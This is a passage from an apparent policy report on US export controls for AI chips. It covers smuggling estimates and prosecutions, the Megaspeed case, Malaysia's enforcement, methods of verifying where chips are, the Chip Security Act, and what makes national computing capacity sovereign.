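| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
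| Both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used part of the CNAS method. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents on Epoch's list, and Megaspeed's share is based on a shortfall that nobody has publicly explained. Without that share, the known cases total about 171,000.

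Researchers find little diversion when they count only what they can trace in documents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the problem, and one US guilty plea covering ten times as much money confirms this.

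Nvidia told The Information, a technology news site, that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched," according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Nvidia's denial is hard to reconcile with the court record.

### Prosecutions

KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) covers what prosecutors called the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Alan Hao Hsu bought H100s and H200s through a shell company, using more than $50 million that prosecutors traced to China. They said they had stopped about $100 million in GPUs from leaving, so the $160 million is the size of the scheme, not the amount China received. Epoch counts 1,776 chips as having arrived.

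The largest case concerns Super Micro. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and an outside broker (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company acting as a front for Chinese buyers bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025. They also allege that the group showed inspectors fake servers in place of the ones it had shipped.

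The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on November 2, and that the manager is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing of the scheme. Despite Sun's plea, the full $2.5 billion remains an allegation.

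In October 2026, US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

Singapore has charged four people and four companies with a different offense, fraud. They allegedly lied to suppliers, including Dell and Super Micro, by saying that Singapore firms would be the end users of the servers. Singapore does not enforce US export controls that other countries have not joined, but it prosecutes lying to a supplier as fraud under its own law. A buyer who tells the truth and then ships the servers to China may therefore avoid a fraud charge in Singapore but still face prison in the United States.

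### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed runs data centers in Southeast Asia and sells computing power to Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). That business is separate from the accusation that the company sent chips to China.

The accusation against Megaspeed rests mainly on a gap of about 50,000 GPUs. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest could be in China, but some could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not visited. The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed helped move about 240,000 chips into China, but Reuters could not verify this.

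The official record is thinner:

- The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list a month later.
- Commerce also carried out a site check and interviews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.
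- On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, citing a significant risk of diversion. Prosecutors had charged no one, according to what The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* describes as a probe still under way.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired lawyers to investigate internally.

Megaspeed became famous because of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on November 12 after acknowledging extramarital affairs. One was with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and NPR said it could not verify the claims. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs rejected reports that the country's authorities had investigated her over intelligence links. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23 after President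 Trump lobbied for him, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Warren accused Huang of lying about what he knew of diversion. Neither Nvidia nor the government has announced a finding that he helped anyone divert chips.

Nvidia cut off Megaspeed 17 months before BIS did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other agencies had favored a listing for months "but Commerce has the pen." Other buyers can therefore lose their supply long before any public decision, on their supplier's judgment alone, with no procedure for contesting it.

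### What import statistics can show

Malaysia's imports of computing hardware rose sharply in 2025. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March, up 366 percent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Notebookcheck put Malaysia's imports for January through April at $6.45 billion, a third more than in all of 2024.

These figures show that a lot of equipment arrived, but not whether it stayed or how much of it was AI servers, because the customs categories also include ordinary computers. Data center construction, server assembly and smuggling would all raise the figures. Nvidia's accounts don't settle the question either, because the company reports revenue by where it bills the customer, not where the chips go.

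Comparing two countries' trade records is a better way to detect smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, because a smuggler has reason to mislabel a shipment leaving Malaysia, where it could be stopped, but little reason to do so when it arrives in China.

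Part of the discrepancy has innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sent. A Malaysian-built server sold through Singapore would therefore appear in China's figures as Malaysian and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Such servers may also contain no restricted chips. Epoch therefore calls the data "consistent with" smuggling worth more than $3 billion, and trade statistics can show little more than that.

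### Malaysia

Malaysia has done more than most countries to keep Washington's trust, and its companies still lost license-free access.

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the US wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). On July 14, 2025, his ministry announced that anyone exporting US-origin AI chips from Malaysia or moving them through the country would need a permit. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) adds that people who know or suspect that an item could be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

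(Some reports give the wrong year. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates the measure to July 2026, but The Jakarta Post carried the same story with "July last year," and the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) analyzed the directive in August 2025.)

Baker McKenzie explains that Malaysia had no list of controlled AI chips, so the ministry based the permit rule on a "catch-all" power over unlisted items that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The rule covers chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, but not who buys them inside the country or who rents them.

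Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October, and linked both seizures to a network behind at least five cases worth more than $25 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1 percent of the gap in the trade records. Officials have not disclosed the type of chip or the final destination.

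#### Who has the chips?

Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, some still under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government does not know how many controlled chips they hold or which of their customers are Chinese. A planned law would make operators disclose their electricity use and how many controlled GPUs they import. Officials expect to introduce the bill in 2027, and the US deadline for existing services to Chinese companies is February 17. Malaysian officials will probably have to rely on voluntary answers until then.

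Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that companies renting out only space and power may not know who uses the machines.

On December 1, Malaysia's investment and trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia chips. He asked how Malaysia was supposed to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips," according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). BIS will soon know more about new chips in Malaysia than the Malaysian government does, because the November rule requires license applications and monthly reports. BIS could also ask Nvidia for older sales records, as it did with Megaspeed.

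The United States counted three blacklisted firms as Malaysian, but Malaysia says only two are. The News International lists the three as MSFusion Sdn Bhd, Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd and PT Megaspeed International. The disputed firm is probably PT Megaspeed International, because "PT" is the Indonesian form for a private company and "Sdn Bhd" is the Malaysian one. Malaysia has told operators not to host the blacklisted firms, lease them space or do business with them.

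Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said his government would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that keep Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia.

#### The economic cost

Data centers and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of the RM350.4 billion in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the US restrictions could cut 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This worst case assumes that data centers are disrupted for six months and builders postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

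An economy growing at 5 percent would then grow at about 4.8 percent. The loss looks small beside the investment figures partly because most of the money in an AI data center is spent on imported equipment, which adds little to the host country's output. Approved projects also take years to build, and some are never built. The loss would be much larger for some operators, especially those in Johor with Chinese tenants.

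### Why these five countries?

The published evidence of diversion varies a great deal among the five countries.

Tom's Hardware reports that the front company in the Super Micro case was based in Thailand and that its servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Before the November rule, Fulcrum, a Singapore commentary site, wrote that reports in May had linked alleged diversion to a Bangkok firm connected to Thailand's sovereign AI efforts. If those reports are right, a government can damage its access to chips by its choice of partner.

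Fulcrum judged Singapore to be in a much stronger position because of its established export controls, but BIS gave it the same license requirement as Thailand. Megaspeed is headquartered in Singapore, and the country's refusal to enforce unilateral US controls may have counted against it.

Indonesia appears in the Megaspeed listing only if PT Megaspeed International is Indonesian. Brazil has no visible connection to that case, and none of the shipments C4ADS traced went through the country. One possible explanation is remote access, since TikTok, owned by China's ByteDance, announced a very large data center in the Brazilian state of Ceará in 2025. But remote access would be a reason to control rentals, which section 744.24 already does worldwide.

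BIS may have been wrong to leave India off the list, because C4ADS found restricted GPUs passing through the country. The amounts were small, and the Indian government has confirmed no smuggling case on the scale of those in Southeast Asia. Even so, a company in India can buy chips without the license that one in Brazil needs, and BIS has published no figures that would justify the difference.

Import volume may explain the choice of countries better than proven smuggling does, because the four Southeast Asian countries are among the ten largest importers of advanced US chips. Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain.

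### Ways of checking on chips

#### Site visits

An inspector can count the servers in a data center and compare the total with purchase records. Neither number is much use without the other, and Megaspeed's shortfall came to light because someone had both.

Site visits can fail to detect diversion. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the group used fake servers in both the manufacturer's own audit and a Commerce Department inspection. Inspectors can make such deception harder by arriving without notice and testing whether the machines work. They can also check whether a site could run the servers its owner has bought. Prosecutors alleged that the front company lacked the capacity to store or use its servers. Checking its power supply might have revealed this.

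#### Records

Sales reports, customs declarations and customer lists cost far less to check than a building does, but a determined smuggler will falsify them, as the charges in Singapore allege. Records are most useful when they come from a source with no reason to lie for the buyer, such as a power company. By the estimate used earlier for Blackwell racks, 10,000 B300s running at full load would draw about 17 megawatts. If a site claims to have that many but draws only two megawatts, the chips are idle, missing or not yet installed. Malaysia's planned law would let officials make this comparison, since it covers both electricity and GPU numbers.

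Insiders can also expose false records. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from export violations, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needs the House's approval.

#### Location verification

A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server in a known place sends it a message, the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of delay.

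If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as its key is secure. Congestion can delay replies, so a slow one is weak evidence of where the chip is.

The method works less well close to China. Hanoi is about 150 kilometers from the border, so a server there would need to receive a chip's reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China.

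A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage, or on a government network that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. A defense ministry that isolates its computers would therefore look the same as a smuggler. The ministry may also object to its national computing system reporting to an American company.

None of these checks covers everything. For a data center in Malaysia, they would work roughly as follows:

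| Event | Site visit | Records | Location verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone ships the chips to China | Detects it if the inspector spots any fakes | Detect it if sales and inventory don't match | Detects that the chips have moved or gone silent |
| The owner sells the chips to an unlicensed company in the next hall | May detect it | Detect it if the sale is recorded | Does not detect it |
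| A Chinese company rents the chips over the internet | Rarely detects it | Detect it if the customer list is honest | Does not detect it |
| Chinese engineers fly in and use the chips | Detects it only on the right day | May detect it through contracts and visitor logs | Does not detect it |

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of checking on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version does not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it lets the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements.

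The committee's text gives the Secretary a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism." A location check would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an operator who knows when auditors are coming can prepare. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the Super Micro allegations support the point. The committee's text does not guarantee that every exported chip will be tagged, although Senator Warren has described the bill as ensuring that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged."

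The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

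Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia had already said in December 2025 that it was developing a service to let data center operators monitor their own GPUs, including where they are. The service could help an honest operator notice a theft or satisfy an inspector, but it is optional, so a smuggler would not install it. It would matter much more if BIS made installation a condition of a license.

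Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Eastland reports that they made few changes. If the defense bill becomes law this December with the committee's deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips that companies export or transfer after that, so it would not cover the hundreds of thousands already in Southeast Asia unless companies transferred them.

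## What makes computing capacity sovereign

A government can meet every condition in the US export rules, receive its chips and still have little say over them. The rules determine who may receive the chips but mostly leave open who runs them afterwards and who gets to use them in an emergency.

Sovereign AI compute is capacity that a state can both count on and direct. A state can have one without the other. If a private data center in Warsaw sells all its capacity to foreign customers, the machines may be safe from foreign governments, but the Polish government can't direct them. A ministry that rents a cluster from an American provider can direct every job on it, but only until the provider ends the service.

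Governments are investing in sovereign computing capacity even though they disagree about what it is. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 state-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, and infrastructure made up 80 percent of the projects from the first half of 2026. Definitions tend to be vague on the points that matter. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), for example, defines its subject as the ability to design, operate and control AI systems "without excessive reliance on external actors," but leaves open how much reliance is excessive. It is easier to ask whether a particular data center is sovereign.

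### Six questions about one building

- **Where do the machines stand?** The host state can inspect and tax them, and in an emergency it can seize them.
- **Who owns them?** The owner can sell them, move them or lease them to someone else.
- **Who operates them?** The operator holds the passwords and decides which jobs run first.
- **Whose law binds the operator?** This can be the law of more than one country.
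- **Who supplies the chips, parts and software updates?**
- **Who can stop the service?** Several people usually can, some of them much faster than others.

A single data center can be under domestic control in some respects and foreign control in others. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes S3NS, a French cloud company that runs on Google's cloud technology and is mostly owned by the French defense group Thales. Its location and operator are also French, and it is seeking France's highest cloud security certification, SecNumCloud, which keeps data under European law. But any Nvidia chips it uses come under US export rules. S3NS or a French court could switch the service off. Google could not do so as easily, but the service would become less secure every month if Google withheld updates.

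Whole countries show the same mismatch. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which ones each country's companies supply and which take place on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four take place in Vietnam, including chip packaging and testing. They add that neither having companies that supply an element nor having it on national territory is enough to give a government control.

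### Measuring compute sovereignty

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute did the first systematic counts. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, groups countries by the chips in the cloud data centers on their territory. Countries in the "Compute North" have chips suited to developing advanced models, those in the "Compute South" mainly have chips for running finished models, and the rest are a "Compute Desert."

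Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu then extended the count in *人工智能计算主权* (a Chinese repost of their English paper). They examined how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies designed the chips. They checked the customer websites of nine leading public cloud providers, which together have about 70 percent of the world market, and recorded which cloud regions offer accelerators. A cloud region is a cluster of large, connected data centers that a provider sells as one location.

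| Level | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Territory | 132 of 225 cloud regions have accelerators. They are in 33 countries, and 24 of those have chips suited to training |
| Provider | US companies run 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6 |
| Chip maker | US companies make over 95 percent of the accelerators. Only the United States and China have domestic makers |

The figures for territory come from ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, those for providers from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* and those for chip makers from Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*. (The Decoder gives 32 countries instead of 33.)

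By this measure, a country can do well on territory and badly on the other two levels. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the right level depends on what a government wants, and that attracting foreign data centers can make supply more secure while using up local electricity, water and land.

The method has two weaknesses for analyzing export controls. It counts regions, so a region with a few hundred H100s counts as much as one with 50,000. It also leaves out computing outside the large public clouds, such as government-owned supercomputers and the clusters of companies like G42 and Humain. The three levels cover the questions about location, ownership and chip supply, but not who operates the machines, whose law applies or who can stop them.

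### How the world's AI compute is spread

Epoch AI published newer figures in October 2026 that measure computing power. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of them went next. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. A Hindi-language explainer from ABP Live puts India's share at 1.6 percent.

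The US share of global AI compute is still rising. The US accounted for 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026 (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is about 18 percent by chip count but lower by computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

An earlier Epoch AI count of known GPU clusters gives a similar result for the United States but a different one for China. As of May 2025, it put the United States at about three-quarters of cluster performance and China at 15 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound because China discloses little. Customs records are also incomplete, since a smuggled chip may never appear in the records of the country where it ends up. The US figure is therefore more reliable than the Chinese one.

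Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The share located in the United States is almost the same, but the two figures don't cover the same chips. Some of the five companies' chips are in Ireland or Johor, and some chips in the United States belong to other owners. Neither figure shows who uses the chips, because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they run on.

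The right to buy chips does not by itself give a country computing capacity. Australia, Italy and South Korea can import covered chips without a license, but as of June 2026 none of them had a major publicly known AI cluster in operation, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). All the major AI data centers reported across Europe appeared to have less combined computing power than one Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The paper attributes this mainly to delay. In its financial model, opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late costs more than $500 million over the center's life, which is a larger cost than if the price of electricity doubled.

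*Visions of Sovereign AI*, by Brause and Mulani, rates twelve countries and blocs on their control over AI capabilities and their ability to sustain them through a shock. It classes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as partially sovereign, and Israel and Singapore as largely dependent. Israel nevertheless has easier access to US chips than Saudi Arabia. This mismatch arises partly because the ratings also cover energy, minerals, data and models, and the Gulf states have plenty of energy. A country can therefore rank high on trusted-partner status and low on sovereignty, or the reverse.

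### The reach of US law over US cloud providers

For many governments, the fourth question is the most sensitive. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the legal risk of relying on foreign providers, especially American ones, is a growing national security motive for building sovereign AI.

The main worry is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities with a valid warrant or order require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The provider can ask a court to cancel the demand in some cases, chiefly when the customer is a foreigner whose country has signed a data-access agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. A European company that does business in the United States can also come under US jurisdiction, so a provider's nationality alone does not determine whether the law applies.

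US cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to address this concern. Meinhardt and colleagues sort them into three types that offer quite different levels of protection.

In the first type, the US company owns and runs the cloud and adds software controls. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that Microsoft can't read their stored data. Data is harder to protect while it is being used, because a chip has to decrypt data to compute with it. Confidential computing reduces this problem by keeping data encrypted outside the processor, but the customer has to trust the processor's maker. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably take this as an admission that such an order is possible.

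In the second type, a local company runs the cloud with the US company's technology, as S3NS does. This can protect the data from US demands if the US company has no access to it. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is a weaker version because Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, although its staff live in the EU and its systems are separate from the rest of Amazon's network.

The third type is a disconnected cloud, which runs inside a secure site without a link to the provider's network. It mostly serves defense and intelligence agencies. It can keep running if the provider cuts it off, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are.

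Sovereign computing capacity built on US-controlled chips is still subject to US export rules. The CLOUD Act applies to whoever controls the data, while the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the chip and stay with it when it changes hands. A French operator outside the reach of the CLOUD Act is therefore still subject to the EAR. According to Computer Weekly's *Kill switch and catch-up* (2026), the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels of autonomy. Level 1 would require keeping data in Europe, and level 4 would require full transparency about the software supply chain and independence from foreign interference. If that independence had to include the supply of accelerators, no European data center that relies on Nvidia chips could reach level 4.

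### Three arrangements compared

The six questions can be asked about three common arrangements. The first is a US company's data center abroad, such as Microsoft's in the Emirates. The second is a state-backed local company that runs licensed US chips, such as Humain in Saudi Arabia. The third is a public supercomputer in an allied country, such as the one Britain plans to spend £750 million on, including £400 million for specialist chips.

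| Question | US company's data center abroad | State-backed company, licensed US chips | Public supercomputer in an allied country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where do the machines stand? | Host state | Host state | Host state |
| Who owns them? | US company | Local company | Host state |
| Who operates them? | US company | Local company | Public agency or university |
| Whose law binds the operator? | US and host state | Host state, plus US license conditions | Host state |
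| Who supplies chips, parts and updates? | Mostly US companies | Mostly US companies | Mostly US companies |
| Who can stop the service quickly? | The company and both governments | The company and the host state, and perhaps Washington through the license | Host state |

With one point for every answer that lies wholly within the host state, the arrangements score one, three and five. The law row puts the public supercomputer ahead of Humain. A British buyer has no license conditions to meet, while Humain has conditions that are still unpublished. The Middle East Institute urged Commerce to publish them so that other buyers would know what to expect. Saudi citizens would also learn what their national AI company has agreed to. (British law is not the only law that matters even for the public machine, because the EAR would still restrict where Britain could send the chips.)

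These scores don't show which arrangement is best. A state that wants the most computing power in the shortest time may do better with the lowest score, because US companies are often the easiest buyers for Washington to approve. When the US granted the first licenses for the Emirates in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that only sites run by approved American operators could use the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. A machine with 500 GPUs can also score five points and still be too small for a country that needs 20,000.

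### If Washington withdraws its trust

Suppose a state-backed company runs 10,000 B300s in a country on good terms with the United States, and relations then worsen. How much of this capacity keeps running depends on which step the US government takes.

If the United States moves a country to a less favored group, suppliers need licenses for new covered chips. A company there that has already installed 10,000 GPUs can keep using them because it received them lawfully, but its expansion slows or stops. Singapore's companies are in roughly this position now.

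**It blocks replacement parts.** GPUs fail, and so do the power supplies, pumps and network switches around them. The company would first use up its spares and then strip parts from broken servers. How long that lasts depends on the failure rate, so the table below assumes two rates. It also shows how far the cluster's share of world computing power would fall as everybody else kept buying. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, from Epoch AI, estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also from Epoch AI, gives a slower rate for chips sold per quarter, about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

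| Years without new chips or parts | GPUs working if 5% fail a year | GPUs working if 10% fail a year | Share of world compute, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,000 | 29–38% |
| 2 | 9,025 | 8,100 | 8–14% |
| 3 | 8,574 | 7,290 | 2–5% |

(The last column uses the 5 percent failure rate. Its lower figures assume growth of 3.3 times a year and its higher ones 2.5 times.)

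After three years, most of the machines still work, but the cluster has lost at least 94 percent of its relative weight. A health ministry that uses it to summarize patient records would hardly notice the loss. A company using it to train models that compete with the leading ones would be unable to keep up well before the machines wore out.

**The US government puts the operator on the Entity List.** This is harsher, because an Entity List license requirement usually covers everything under the EAR, including ordinary US-made network cards. The rules for software are less clear. Drivers that anyone can download are generally exempt, but updates that a vendor provides only to paying customers may be covered. A cautious vendor might stop dealing with the operator, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed long before the US government listed it. Paid software that needs regular renewal could then stop working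 within months.

A US company's data center is the most exposed to a sudden cutoff, because the US government can order the company to end the service. In a similar case, Computer Weekly reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5, with no exemption for allies and no appeal. The department began lifting the ban only after weeks of diplomatic trouble. The order concerned a model rather than chips, but a hospital in Lyon that depended on the model would have lost it at once, while a hospital running a downloaded open-weight model on its own GPUs would have been able to continue.

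Turning to another chip supplier would not help much. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028, Epoch AI expects that share to be perhaps only 1 percent if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Chinese companies want most of Huawei's chips, and a buyer elsewhere could violate General Prohibition 10.

### A crisis with a foreign tenant

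Now suppose that relations with Washington are fine, but the company has leased 8,000 of its 10,000 GPUs to a foreign AI developer for three years. Local customers use 90 percent of the rest. When an epidemic breaks out, the health ministry wants 1,500 GPUs that afternoon to screen possible drugs, but only 200 are free.

This arrangement scores well on most of the six questions because the chips are on the state's territory and a state-backed company owns and operates them, but the contract with the tenant is a problem. The government could use emergency powers to take the capacity and compensate the tenant later, but the company would have to break its promise to a customer that provides most of its revenue, and future tenants would notice the breach.

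Taking over an American tenant's own servers would be riskier still. In Malaysia, transferring covered chips from a US company to a local owner now requires a license, so a ministry that seized the servers might be using them in breach of US rules. Ordering the company to keep the servers and run the ministry's jobs on them would be safer. But the company might refuse, and the ministry would need passwords held by the company's staff to run the jobs itself.

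A cheaper option is a recall clause in the lease, under which the tenant agrees to give up, say, 2,000 GPUs at 24 hours' notice in exchange for lower rent. The clause costs much less than leaving 2,000 GPUs idle, but a government has to ask for it before the crisis, and a developer in the middle of a training run would want a large discount. National companies that rely on one foreign tenant have the least bargaining power.

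The tenant can also leave. In 2026, OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK project on its own initiative, without any change in export controls. This was a serious setback for Britain's plans.

### Does dependence on US chips empty the word?

By one argument, a country doesn't have sovereignty over anything another state can take away, and Washington can stop the supply of almost every advanced accelerator. On this view, a national data center full of Nvidia chips still relies on a foreign capability. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a paradox in which the companies that sell sovereignty promise countries ownership of their AI systems while making them more dependent on American technology. Code written for Nvidia's chips is expensive to move to other chips, and Nvidia's most viable rivals are also American. Nvidia has a clear interest in sovereign AI, which reportedly brings in about $30 billion,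 or 14 percent of its revenue.

If the argument means that computing capacity must be fully independent to be sovereign, the definition is too narrow to be useful to most countries. Only the United States and China have domestic accelerator makers, and even China has depended on smuggled and licensed foreign chips, so at most two countries could qualify.

The United States can stop future deliveries of chips, but it has no easy way to switch off chips that a foreign state owns and runs itself. How much a cutoff would matter depends on what the state wants the capacity for. If it wants to compete with the leading developers, losing access to new chips would leave it unable to do so within about two years. A state that wants to run public services and keep sensitive data at home needs far less capacity. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, which is well behind the best ones. The canton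 of Ticino then adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

Those who defend dependence within limits call it "managed interdependence." Brookings (2026) advises countries to map their dependencies layer by layer, add suppliers where they can, and insist on technical standards that let them switch. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls complete sovereignty unrealistic for most nations. Some go further and put access ahead of control. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can outweigh sovereignty. ICLE, a US law and economics think tank, says the EU's cloud proposal matters to European users mainly because of how it affects their access to the most advanced computing power. It contrasts this with a campaign by France and the heads of 25 European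 cloud companies for rules on ownership and "effective control." Those companies would gain from such rules, which would reserve a share of public contracts for them.

The reply is convincing about data and use, because a state can keep its records under its own law, choose its own models and decide which jobs come first even if every chip is American. It is weaker about supply. Diversifying among Nvidia, AMD and Google gives little protection because all three are subject to the same export rules, and no technical standard would have kept Claude Fable 5 available in June.

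The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a middle position, in which a state controls a deliberately small amount of compute, enough to make its dependence reversible. Without that compute, the state would have nothing to fall back on, and foreign providers could ignore its rules. For example, if a country's essential services need 2,000 GPUs and a tenth fail every year, it needs about 2,750 at the start to last three years without outside help. A store of spare parts would reduce that number.

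The institute proposes that states pool this reserve. Pooling makes it cheaper but raises the same six questions between friendly states. If Portugal and Finland share a cluster in Finland, Portugal relies on machines abroad that a foreign agency runs, and both countries may need them in the same week.

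## How other countries obtain capacity

Outside the Gulf, India and most of Europe can buy covered chips without a license. Armenia and Kazakhstan need licenses but start with a presumption of approval, while Brazil has faced case-by-case review since November 2026. Easy permission does not guarantee much capacity. Armenia, with about three million people, hosts a project whose announced GPUs slightly outnumber those in India's public program.

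### India: public subsidies for private chips

India would have faced a cap under the AI Diffusion Rule, but Indian-owned companies can now buy as many covered chips as they can pay for.

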